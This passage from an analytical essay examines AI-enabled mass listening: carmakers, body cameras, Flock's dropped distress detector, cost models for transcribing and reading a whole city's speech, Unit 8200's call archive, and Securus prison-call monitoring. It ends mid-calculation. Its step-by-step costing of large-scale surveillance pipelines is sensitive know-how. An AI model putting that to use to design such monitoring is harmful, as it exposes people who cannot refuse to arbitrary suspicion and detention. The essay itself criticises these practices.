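For someone with five companions, the chance that at least one of them is wearing a recorder is about 5 percent if one person in a hundred wears one, and 41 percent if one in ten does. This assumes that wearers are spread evenly, but they probably cluster in certain jobs and cities, so some people's conversations are already much more exposed than others'.

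### Cars and body cameras

Cars have microphones for phone calls and voice commands, and normally use them only when someone presses a button or says a wake word. But Schneier's footnotes mention a car company whose passengers' conversations go to Gemini. Cars suit transcription fairly well because they hold few people, who stay in their seats. To monitor every journey, the carmaker would have to leave the microphone on and send the sound or a transcript over the car's mobile connection.

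A police officer usually turns on a body camera at the start of an encounter. Many cameras also save about the previous 30 seconds of video, often without sound. The police upload the file to an evidence store, which the camera's manufacturer may run. Since 2024 Axon, a major American supplier, has sold software that drafts police reports from the recorded speech, so some forces already transcribe their recordings. If the police decided to search the whole archive, they would need more computing power but no new microphones.

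The archive includes victims, witnesses and passers-by as well as suspects, and some of the recordings come from inside people's homes. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes systems for "real-time crime centers" that let police combine immense amounts of data, which could come to include transcripts of these recordings. But body cameras cover only the places officers go, and Vishnoi and colleagues' results suggest that the sound is often too poor for anyone to rely on the transcript of a particular sentence.

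### Flock's distress detection

Cities install microphones on poles or buildings as gunshot sensors, to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Software on each sensor analyses the surrounding sound and sends an alert when it detects something like a shot. The saved recordings can include voices. Prosecutors have tried to use speech from these sensors as evidence in at least two American cases. A California court allowed it in *People v. Johnson*, and a Massachusetts court rejected it in *Commonwealth v. Denison*.

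Flock Safety, best known for its number-plate cameras, also sells gunshot sensors. By October 2025 it was offering a new function for these sensors, to detect "human distress" from sound. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected at once. Its article *Flock’s Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2025) called the product troubling and warned that it could cause problems for the cities that adopted it.

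On 17 July 2026, Guariglia (2026) reported in *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout of Audio “Distress Detection” of Human Voices* that Flock had since announced it would end the function. Guariglia describes the announcement as ending a pilot, which suggests a limited trial, but the EFF's headline calls it a rollout. Because the EFF had campaigned against the function, its articles are better evidence of what happened than of how well the detector worked.

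Detecting a scream is easier than transcribing a conversation, because the software doesn't have to recognise any words. But it still has to analyse every voice within range, and screams at football matches and in playgrounds could cause false alarms. Transcribing talk on the street would be much harder, because traffic, wind and distance make speech less clear in recordings from a sensor on a pole. A search for a few expected words or sounds might still work, as GCHQ's search for spoken phone numbers did.

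Distress detection could have turned a city's existing gunshot detectors into voice detectors through a software update, without any new hardware. Amazon similarly changed speakers that people already owned when it ended local processing. New software can't always add such features to old devices. Siri Recap, for example, needs a chip that older Apple Watches lack. But a microphone good enough to pick up a scream already picks up some speech. When a city council approves such a sensor, it approves what the vendor's software does at the time, and the vendor can change that later unless the contract forbids it.

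## What would it cost to listen to a whole population?

Suppose an agency obtains two hours of recorded speech a day from each person in a city of one million, or two million hours a day in total. To hear it all, the agency would need 250,000 people listening eight hours a day, a quarter of the city, or 350,000 if they worked five days a week. If all the recordings were phone calls between residents, each call would be counted once for each person on it, and recording it only once would halve the figures that follow.

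Even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had far fewer people than that. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. A city of one million would have had a proportional share of about 5,500 staff, who would have heard about 2 percent of the recordings if they had done nothing but listen.

Almost no government could afford to pay people to do the full job. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour, including benefits. At that rate, listening to the city would cost $100 million a day. Clerks paid a fifth as much would still cost $20 million a day.

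### Transcribing the recordings

Srivastav and colleagues measure a recogniser's speed by dividing the length of the audio by the time taken to transcribe it. IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 1B, one of the most accurate on their leaderboard, runs at 280 times real time. One processor can therefore transcribe

24 × 280 = 6,720 hours of speech a day,

and the city needs 2,000,000 / 6,720, or about 300 processors.

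That test used an NVIDIA A100, a 2020 data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which transcribed up to 64 short English clips at once. Newer chips are faster, but a system that transcribes calls live can't always fill such large batches. The figure of 300 also assumes that the processors run day and night, so some daytime speech has to wait. Keeping up with speech spread evenly over 16 waking hours would take about 450 processors.

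Long recordings slow some recognisers down much more than others. The table shows how many A100s the city would need at the speeds Srivastav and colleagues measured.

| Recogniser | Speed on short clips | Processors needed | Speed on long recordings | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 3,330 | 26 | 1,000 | 84 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 525 | 159 | 418 | 200 |
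| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 418 | 200 | 16.1 | 5,176 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 146 | 571 | 68.6 | 1,215 |

An agency that chose its software carelessly could thus need dozens of times more hardware than one that chose well. But even 5,000 processors is a modest number for a government. Assuming a round figure of $2 an hour to rent each processor, 300 of them would cost $14,400 a day, or less than a cent per hour of speech.

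### Reading the transcripts

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a word or piece of a word. An hour of talk at 8,000 words comes to about 12,000 tokens once the transcript includes speaker labels and times. The whole city would produce 24 billion tokens a day. At a price of p dollars per million tokens, a model could read them all for

24,000 × p dollars a day.

Prices differ greatly between models and change often, so the table uses round figures rather than any company's price list. The last two columns assume that a cheap model first processes everything, at $0.10 per million tokens or $2,400 a day, and passes only some of it to the stronger model.

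| Price of the stronger model, per million tokens | It reads everything | It reads 10 percent | It reads 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $24,000 | $4,800 | $2,640 |
| $5 | $120,000 | $14,400 | $3,600 |
| $10 | $240,000 | $26,400 | $4,800 |

With a $5 model, a filter that passes on 1 percent of calls cuts the cost by 97 percent. A stricter filter saves little more, because the cheap model that does the filtering already accounts for most of the remaining cost. But the $5 model never processes the calls that the filter discards, which could include the one between Nadia and Tom.

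These estimates leave out the instructions given to the model and the text it writes. Attaching a 500-token instruction to every ten-minute call would add a quarter to the cost of reading the transcripts. Providers also charge for the text a model writes, usually at a higher rate. A 200-token note on each hour of speech, at five times the reading price, would add about a twelfth to the reading cost. A model that reasons at length before answering could cost several times more.

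Asking new questions about old conversations is expensive if the model has to reread everything. A year of the city's talk is nearly 9 trillion tokens. Reading them would cost about $876,000 at $0.10 per million tokens, or about $44 million at $5 per million. Searching the archive first, or using the forms described earlier, would avoid most of that cost.

### Keeping the recordings

The best public clue to the size of a real archive is in +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. It cites leaked documents suggesting that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands in July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. It is not known how much of the data belonged to the unit that intercepts calls. The two figures work out to 57.5 megabytes per hour of audio, or 128 kilobits a second. This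 is a common setting for music files, so the 200 million hours may be a conversion from the number of terabytes rather than a count of recordings.

Speech needs much less space than music, and mobile networks have long carried calls at about 12 kilobits a second.

| What the agency keeps | Per hour of speech | City, per day | City, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio at 128 kilobits a second | 57.5 megabytes | 115 terabytes | 42,000 terabytes |
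| Audio at 24 kilobits a second | 10.8 megabytes | 21.6 terabytes | 7,900 terabytes |
| Transcripts only | 48 kilobytes | 0.1 terabytes | 35 terabytes |

A year of transcripts would fit on a few large hard disks. At an assumed price of $20 a terabyte, disks for a year of compressed audio would cost about $160,000, not including servers, electricity and spare copies.

Real programmes can cost far more than this estimate. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft expected its work with the Israeli unit to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and one source said moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers would have. The contract presumably covered more than disk space, but an agency pays for engineers, security and convenience as well as hardware. An official who wants a project badly enough may also not look for the cheapest way to do it.

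### Conversations across a room

All of this assumes fairly clear speech, such as phone calls. With ambient audio, software may first have to work out who is speaking and separate the voices, which takes far more computing than transcribing clear speech.

Kamo, Tawara and colleagues (2024), in *NTT Multi-Speaker ASR System for the DASR Task of CHiME-8 Challenge*, describe three versions of a system for distant conversation. The lightest took 2.46 hours to process each hour of an office meeting on one NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor. At that speed the city would need

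2,000,000 × 2.46 / 24 = 205,000 processors.

The two more accurate versions took 3.14 and 4.03 hours, which would require about 262,000 and 336,000 processors. Even the lightest version is slower than a person, who can listen to an hour of talk in an hour, but a processor can run all night.

The meetings were recorded with seven microphones, and much of the extra work comes from using them all. The software looks for speakers on each microphone's recording separately and then combines the results. For every stretch of speech, it then fits a new statistical model of the sound in the room and uses that model to suppress the other voices before transcribing it. The seven channels also take up more space, about 800 megabytes an hour when uncompressed at 16,000 samples a second, which is 75 times as much as the compressed speech in the table.

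The figure of 205,000 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Kamo and colleagues call their timings "only indicative", and *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* notes that the team had done no optimisation. Contestants were competing on accuracy and had little reason to save computing time.

When a meeting is recorded with a single distant microphone, a common method runs the recogniser once for every person present, so a meeting of seven takes seven passes. A more recent paper, *Efficient Conversational Multi-Talker ASR with Predicted Speaker-Agnostic Activity Streams* (He, Rybicka and colleagues, 2026), instead sorts everyone's speech into two streams, putting people who talk at the same time into different ones. The recogniser then needs only two passes however many people are present. This made processing 44 percent faster on meetings with about four speakers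 and 87 percent faster on meetings with seven, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

They saved more computation by also dropping the usual diarization step, which examines each moment of a recording ten times in overlapping windows. A single model that predicts the two streams directly from the sound raised the gains to 79 and 132 percent, but errors rose by 10 and 21 percent relative to the slower method. If similar gains were possible with the CHiME-8 system, it would need between about 88,000 and 115,000 processors instead of 205,000.

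The method can't represent three people talking at once, which happened during 8 percent of the speech in He and colleagues' dinner-party recordings. It also discards the speakers' identities, so an agency that wants to know who said what has to spend some of the saved time recovering them.

It would be much cheaper to skip the separation and run an ordinary recogniser on the raw sound. The number of processors needed would fall back towards 300, but the transcripts would be much worse. An agency that wants only the subject of each conversation might accept that, since summaries can still be useful despite many transcription errors. It could then rerun the few recordings that look interesting with separation. Reprocessing 1 percent of the city's speech this way would take about 2,050 extra processors instead of 205,000.

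Ambient microphones also pick up a lot of unwanted audio. A device recording for all 16 waking hours would produce eight times as much audio as in the example, most of it silence, traffic or television. Speech detection can remove the silence at little cost, but not the television, which also contains speech. If five friends at a table each wear a recorder, the agency receives five recordings of the same conversation.

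### Transcribing on people's own devices

An agency could avoid most of the transcription bill if phones and laptops transcribed the speech. Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) show in *WhisperKit* that this is practical for a large recogniser. Their company, Argmax, adapted a version of Whisper with about a billion parameters to transcribe live speech on Apple devices with a delay of 0.46 seconds.

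Without changes like these, live transcription wastes computation. Whisper processes sound in 30-second blocks, so a program that updates its text every second has to process a new block each time, mostly filled with silence. For one minute of speech, it may process 30 minutes of sound. Durmus and colleagues retrained the part of the model that analyses sound to treat each block as two halves, so that it could compute the result for an empty half once and reuse it. This cut the time for each pass by about 65 percent. They also compressed the model from 1.6 to 0.6 gigabytes, with a small loss of accuracy, and cut the energy that the text-writing part uses at each step by 75 percent. They timed the sound-analysis part on a powerful MacBook Pro, so those results are weaker evidence about what an ordinary phone could do all day on its battery.

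The device's owner would then pay for the chip and the electricity. Each person's two hours of speech would become about 96 kilobytes of text. Text from the whole city would average about 9 megabits a second, which an ordinary home broadband connection can carry. Sending the compressed audio instead would take about 2,000 megabits a second.

Transcribing on phones would save little money for clear speech, because central transcription costs only about $14,400 a day in the example. It would save much more for distant conversations, but Durmus and colleagues did not test whether a phone could separate several voices. An agency that received only text could not re-transcribe the audio later with better software, and it would still need control over the software on a million devices.

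### How far the price has fallen

Bankston and Soltani made similar calculations for tracking a person's movements. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

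By their estimates, following a car secretly for 28 days with five agents in five cars cost $275 an hour. A radio beeper on the car reduced this to about $105, but two agents still had to drive within range. GPS cost $0.36 an hour, since nobody had to follow the car, and the cheapest phone company charged the equivalent of $0.04 an hour to track a phone. The largest proportional drop came when agents no longer had to be on duty throughout. Similarly, software that helps people listen faster will probably save some of the cost of monitoring speech, while software that replaces them will probably save nearly all of it.

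Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for courts. If a new surveillance technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the law should restrict it. They admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They expect critics to object that the rule punishes the police for being efficient, and reply that efficiency is welcome but a radical increase in police power needs new limits.

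In the example city, transcribing clear speech and reading it with a filter and a $5 model costs about $18,000 a day, or 0.9 cents an hour, which is more than 5,000 times cheaper than a listener paid $50 an hour. At the same assumed rent, the lightest CHiME-8 system costs $4.92 an hour. That is only about ten times cheaper than the listener, so a small change in processor prices could move it across Bankston and Soltani's tenfold threshold. The comparison is rough because they estimated the cost of collecting locations and left out equipment and later review, and review is the expensive part of monitoring speech.

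### Costs that do not fall

At $18,000 a day, the computing comes to about $6.60 a year for each resident. Other parts of the job would cost far more.

If the agency can't use microphones that people already own, it has to buy and install its own. A million wristbands at $75 each, the price of Amazon's Bee Frontier, would cost as much as 11 years of computing, and people would still have to agree to wear them. Sensors on buildings need power, repairs and the owners' permission. Sending the audio is cheap where phones already have a data connection, but a hidden recorder may need its own connection or a person to collect the audio.

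The agency needs people to check the alerts. If the average conversation lasts ten minutes, the city has 12 million of them a day. If the software flags one in a thousand and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the agency needs 250 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. At $50 an hour, they cost $100,000 a day, more than five times as much as the computing. Flagging one in ten thousand would cut the cost of review to $10,000 a day, but the agency would risk missing more of what it is looking for.

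Acting on the alerts costs the most. Following someone secretly with five cars costs $6,600 a day by Bankston and Soltani's figures. If 1 percent of the 12,000 daily alerts each led to one day of this surveillance, the bill would be $792,000 a day, 44 times the cost of transcribing and reading everything said in the city. An agency with a fixed budget could therefore afford to record and search everyone's speech long before it could afford to investigate everyone it found suspicious. Some responses, such as refusing a permit or adding a name to a list, are much cheaper than following people.

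## Who already analyses speech in bulk?

The fullest public account of an agency recording and searching a population's phone calls is about Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which does similar work to the NSA. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Their journalists interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. Many details depend on the word of these anonymous interviewees, but Microsoft later found evidence for part of the story.

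### From suspects to everyone

The project grew out of a wave of attacks on Israelis in 2015. Many of the attackers were Palestinian teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command, later wrote in a book that traditional intelligence is helpless against such attackers because they may not know even a day beforehand what they are going to do. An officer who served under him said that Sariel responded by "tracking everyone, all the time".

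His reasoning is partly persuasive, because a list of suspects doesn't help against people who were never suspects. But it also counts against his remedy, because someone who attacks on the day they decide to may leave no earlier conversation for software to find.

Unit 8200 had built a system called "noisy message", which collects Palestinians' text messages and rates how dangerous each one is. Recorded calls take up far more space than texts, and the unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. In late 2021 Sariel, by then head of the unit, went to Microsoft's headquarters and won support for a separate, customised area of Azure, the company's cloud platform. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit were building it by early 2022, and some of the Microsoft employees had served in the unit. With the extra space, the unit began storing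 the calls of millions of people.

Several Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". That would be 24 million calls a day, or four to five for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, probably most of the calls they make. The recordings also include calls to Israeli and international numbers, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. Unit 8200 typically keeps the audio for about a month, or longer if analysts need it.

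These figures help to interpret the 11,500 terabytes mentioned earlier, which cover Israeli military data in general and would hold about 200 million hours of audio. Suppose the unit reached its goal and the average call lasted three minutes. A month of calls would then come to

1,000,000 × (3 / 60) × 24 × 30 = 36 million hours,

less than a fifth of the total. So either the unit kept many calls for much longer than a month, or most of the 11,500 terabytes was something else. Dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, which makes the second explanation quite likely.

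### Searching the calls

In an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer said that the army uses Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He can quickly search the text for terms and patterns, for example to find people giving each other directions. The army's own AI systems can then help pinpoint the places they mention, and officers can check the text against the army's targeting systems.

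Ahram Online's *US giants supplied Israel with AI models* reports that each intercepted call comes with the time and the names and numbers of the people on it. This saves the Israeli army much of the work of identifying speakers, although the names can be wrong when people borrow phones. Listening to the original audio takes an extra step, which officers may skip when they are in a hurry.

In the same investigation, the Associated Press noted that Whisper can add violent rhetoric that nobody spoke. The Microsoft records it saw show heavy use of OpenAI models but don't name them, so it isn't known whether the army used Whisper. The risk would be greater here than in ordinary transcription, because a search for threats retrieves violent sentences, and any that the software invented would make up a larger share of the results than of the whole archive.

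Unit 8200 also has its own language models. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025) describes small models that sort information, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and make keyword searches more efficient. Two sources said these models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that looks for words suggesting "troublemaking", and said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid.

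People who are angry about the occupation, people who want to attack a soldier and people who will throw a stone are usually different people. Research on emotion and attitude suggests that software can identify a political opinion much more reliably than it can predict an act. None of the sources gave figures for how often the predictions came true.

### A model trained on private calls

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Israeli army set up a team to find military uses for the technology. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, described its early hopes in a 2024 lecture in Tel Aviv. The team imagined AI agents that would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict who the next terrorist would be.

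Unit 8200 made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it install the model on an internal network, although the army later bought access to OpenAI models through Azure. The available models handled standard written Arabic but not spoken dialects. Sayedoff said the army needed a model trained "on the dialects that hate us".

There is little spoken Arabic on the internet to train on, but Unit 8200 had a great deal of it in its recordings. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, experts from technology companies also joined the unit as reservists. According to one source, the unit trained its model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. At 8,000 words an hour, that is equivalent to 12.5 million hours of speech. A million three-minute calls an hour would supply that much in about ten days.

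Calls with no intelligence value were useful for training the model. A security source gave the example of someone phoning to say they are waiting outside a school. An analyst would ignore the call, but it teaches the model how people talk. Zach Campbell, a technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, objected that the army was using the private conversations of people it did not suspect of anything to build a tool that could later cast suspicion on them.

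The model was meant to let officers ask questions about a particular person. Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists. Its joint head, Ori Goshen, said that, unlike with a search tool, an officer could ask whether two people had ever met without having to find each record separately across many sources. He also warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. A false claim that someone met a militant may be enough to put that person under suspicion.

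Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the large model existed. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and in March 2025 it was unclear whether the army had started using it. In a later New York Times investigation, summarised in Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, nine senior Israeli and American security officials described an Arabic model behind a chatbot that analyses text messages, social media posts and other material. This may be the same model. If so, the army had probably started using it, but the description doesn't establish that officers were questioning it about recorded calls.

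### Attacks prevented, and arrests on demand

Several intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said it was reassuring to know that the system picks up a remark such as "I want to become a martyr". The published account does not identify any attack that was prevented, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The omission is only weak evidence that there were none, since intelligence agencies usually keep such successes secret.

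The archive did not prevent the attack of 7 October, in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people. Sariel resigned in September 2024 over the intelligence failures. The attack is not quite a fair test of mass listening, because it is not clear how many of Gaza's calls Unit 8200 was storing by then. An intelligence officer said that enthusiasm for putting Gaza's data in the cloud grew after the war began. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) quotes the critic Ran Heilbrunn, who argued that the unit had persuaded itself that speech-to-text software and Google searches could replace people fluent in Arabic. As his criticism suggests, software can give an agency the impression that it understands a population when hardly anyone on its staff can follow an ordinary conversation.

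In the West Bank, Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for six months at a time, without charge or trial and on evidence it does not disclose. Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough. One officer who had recently served there said that when the army wants to arrest someone and lacks a good enough reason, it searches the archive for one. By his account, hardly anyone in the territories is now "clean".

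Translation software made the practice easier. Commanders used to depend on Unit 8200's language centres for material in Hebrew. Now, without knowing any Arabic, they can read raw intercepts in translation and pick suspects from a growing list for each town or village. One source mentioned a division commander who wanted 100 arrests a month in his area. A linguist handling such a call might have noticed that a threat was a joke or a line from a song, so the software sped up the work but may also have removed a check on mistakes.

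Sources told +972 Magazine that language models and large-scale surveillance had greatly increased the number of arrests. They gave no figures, and the war would probably have led to more arrests anyway. Misuse of intercepted calls also predates the use of AI to analyse them. More than a decade ago, former soldiers of Unit 8200 testified that they had monitored civilians with no link to militants, looking for blackmail material such as debts, illnesses or sexual orientation.

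The most serious claim, made by three intelligence sources, is that Unit 8200 used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Before the August report, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there.

### Denials and a cut-off

Microsoft (2025) published that statement in May after an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. The work included interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft confirmed that it sold Israel's defence ministry cloud storage, software and AI services, including translation. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines.

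When the report on the call archive appeared in August, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company had worked with Unit 8200 on cybersecurity and had never known that the unit was storing civilians' phone calls. The company also said that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. But the leaked documents record Nadella calling the partnership "critical", and one describes daily contact between the engineers. The documents do not seem to state openly what the project was for. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them that it was running out of room for audio files.

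The army first replied that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, it told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account of what it sold the defence ministry.

On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) explained that the investigators had worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and had not opened the customer's files. The evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

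Microsoft therefore confirmed less than many headlines suggested. Its records could show how much storage a customer used and which services the customer ran, but not whose voices were in the files. The company seems to have been blunter in private. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, cite sources familiar with the matter who said Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken Microsoft's terms of service by storing the surveillance data.

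The cut-off came seven weeks after the first report, and the unit appears to have used that time to protect its data. Davies and Abraham reported that it moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer the archive to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to their questions. Berger notes that military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had backed up the data before the cut-off and that the army had lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but the unit could easily have copied the files before losing access.

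In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human-rights laws in France and Germany might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The restriction came instead from Microsoft, which enforced its own terms after journalists told it what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without examining its customer's files.

In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human-rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). The company published its final report in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that the findings had not changed since September. In it, Microsoft promises to review national-security contracts more closely before signing them, check existing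 ones periodically, and give clearer guidance to staff who hold foreign security clearances. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through a new channel.

The point about clearances probably reflects what the inquiry found in Israel. Sources told Davies and Abraham (*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, 2026) that the inquiry had looked at employees in Tel Aviv who felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the army. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. Israeli media linked the departure to breaches of the company's code of ethics, which the final report does not discuss.

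Microsoft still sells cloud and AI services, including translation, to the ministry. It is unknown what happened to the calls. On this, the company's final report only cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move them to a competitor.

### Prison telephones

American prisons and jails have recorded most of their inmates' calls for years. Software can process these calls more easily than most other private speech because they pass through a single company's system, which logs the caller and the number dialled, and because both speakers are close to a microphone.

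Securus Technologies, one of the main suppliers, began building AI tools from its recordings in 2023. Its president, Kevin Elder, described them to MIT Technology Review in late 2025. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* summarises that interview for a campaign against high call charges. According to the summary, Securus built one model from seven years of calls from Texas prisons and had been testing a broader one for about a year at sites it would not name. The tools can analyse phone calls, video calls, text messages and emails, and they pass suspicious items to people who decide what to do.

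Elder said the aim was to detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", so that staff could step in earlier, for instance before someone smuggles contraband into a prison. Scripps News reported that the system can do this during a call. Securus says it could build separate models for individual states or counties. A model trained on local calls might learn slang that a general one would misread.

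Learning which conversations lead to crimes is harder, because the crimes on record are mostly the ones that staff discovered. If Securus used those as examples, the model may be good at finding the kinds of plan that prisons already catch but miss others. The company has not disclosed how it labelled the calls, how many the pilot flagged or how many of the flags were correct.

An older case gives some support to the idea that software can find things in prison calls that people miss. New Scientist's *Prisoners’ code word caught by software that eavesdrops on calls* describes a prison where inmates could phone only a few approved numbers. Software from Intelligent Voice processed the recordings, which led to the discovery that "three-way" was code. Prisoners used it to ask the friend or parent who answered to add someone to the call who wasn't on their list. The staff who monitored the calls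 had not noticed. A list of suspicious words would not have helped, because nobody knew to include this one. But many callers described this common trick in the same way, and a plan that two people discuss once would leave much less of a pattern.

LEO Technologies, one of Securus's competitors, sells a system called Verus that transcribes prison calls with Amazon's speech recognition software and searches them for key words.

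Inmates hear a message that the prison is recording the call, but they probably don't expect a company to train software on it. For many of them, the phone is the only way to talk to their families. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, pointed out that Securus charges prisoners for the calls and pays them nothing for the data it collects from them. The recordings also include people whom no court has sentenced, such as the relatives and friends on the other end and the many people in jail awaiting trial.

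Prisoners may also end up paying for the monitoring. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, adopted much lower limits on the price of prison calls. It postponed them in June 2025, and on 28 October it voted to raise them by up to 83 percent. In state prisons, the limit rose from 6 to 11 cents a minute. The new rules also let companies pass on the cost of recording and monitoring calls, Prison Phone Justice reported before they took effect.

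The extra five cents a minute comes to $3 an hour, while transcribing and analysing an hour of clear speech cost less than one cent in the example of the city of one million. The increase has to cover much more than computing, including staff who review calls, and a small system would cost more per hour than a citywide one. Even so, the rules let prison phone companies collect plenty of money for AI from the people they monitor.

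### Banks, call centres and voice samples

Intelligent Voice originally wrote its software for British banks, which must record certain calls to comply with financial regulations. Like prisons, which record calls for security, the banks had built up archives too large for anyone to search by ear. The software needed little change to be used on prisoners' calls.

Call centres also record conversations with customers, usually after a message about quality or training. Supervisors once listened to a small sample, but companies such as NICE and Verint now sell software that can transcribe every call and score it, for example on whether the employee read out a required statement or the customer sounded upset. Software can check for a required statement fairly reliably because the wording is known in advance. Scoring emotion is much less reliable, as Kawaoto and colleagues found in tests on such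 calls. Customers who dislike this can often write to the company instead, but employees have to accept it on every call or find another job, and a wrong score may affect their pay.

China's best-known programme aims to identify speakers by their voices. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the police were building a national database of voice samples and working with iFlytek, a large Chinese speech-technology company, on a system to pick out particular voices in phone conversations. The police had collected samples from tens of thousands of people in a trial in Anhui province. This evidence is old, and it does not show that the police transcribe the nation's calls or use language models to read them. However, a government with both a voice database and a call archive could find a person's recorded calls on any phone.

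### Captive speakers

The people in the best-documented cases have very little power to refuse.

| Who does the monitoring | Whose speech | What it would take to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 | Palestinians, and anyone on the phone with them | Moving to encrypted calls, where the connection is good enough |
| Securus | Prisoners, their families and their friends | Giving up phone calls, and often all regular contact |
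| Banks and call centres | Employees and customers | For employees, changing jobs |

Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, and prisoners cannot choose another phone company, so an organisation that monitors them is likely to face fewer complaints that it has to answer. These cases fit two explanations. Mass listening may start where resistance is weakest and spread from there, as software did from banks to prisons, or courts, voters and customers may so far have kept it away from everyone else.

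These are also just the cases that became public. Journalists learned of Unit 8200's archive from leaks and insiders, and Securus described its own product. An agency with more discreet staff could be doing something similar without outsiders knowing. Former British and American security officials told +972 Magazine that Israel takes greater risks than their own countries in using AI for intelligence analysis. According to the same investigation, the CIA has a tool like ChatGPT for openly available information, and British agencies are developing their own language models. This does not show that either country analyses private calls in bulk.

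Nearly all the recordings in these cases are of calls, which are much easier to collect and transcribe than conversations in rooms. Flock's abandoned distress detector would have listened to people in the street but was not designed to transcribe what they said. There is no comparable public evidence that anyone transcribes the everyday talk of a whole population in its homes and cafés.

The largest gap in the record is how accurate these systems are. The Israeli army said its procedures ensure "maximum accuracy" but gave no number. The only error rate from the Israeli investigations is for Lavender, a program that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as likely militants. Lavender looked for characteristics it had learned to associate with militants, so its error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of software that reads transcripts. But the army knew that about one in ten of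 the people Lavender marked were wrongly identified and used it anyway, and sources described the human check as a "rubber stamp".

Intelligence sources said that in the West Bank, the language models' accuracy mattered less than the number of arrests they made possible. A prison that wants to stop smuggling has more reason to care about accuracy, and it could test its system without much expense. Reviewers already listen to the calls that the software flags. If they also listened to a random sample of the other calls, the prison could estimate how much the software misses.

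## How many people would be flagged by mistake?

The value of a monitoring system's flags depends on the software's errors and, even more, on how rare the target is. The base rate, b, is the share of conversations that really concern the target. The detection rate, d, is the share of those that the software flags, and f is the false-positive rate. Then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Take the city of one million people again, with a round ten conversations a day for each resident, or 10 million in all. Suppose that 100 of them concern a real plot. The software catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest, which would be very good for software that has to interpret private talk. Each day it flags

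100 × 0.9 = 90 conversations about a plot and

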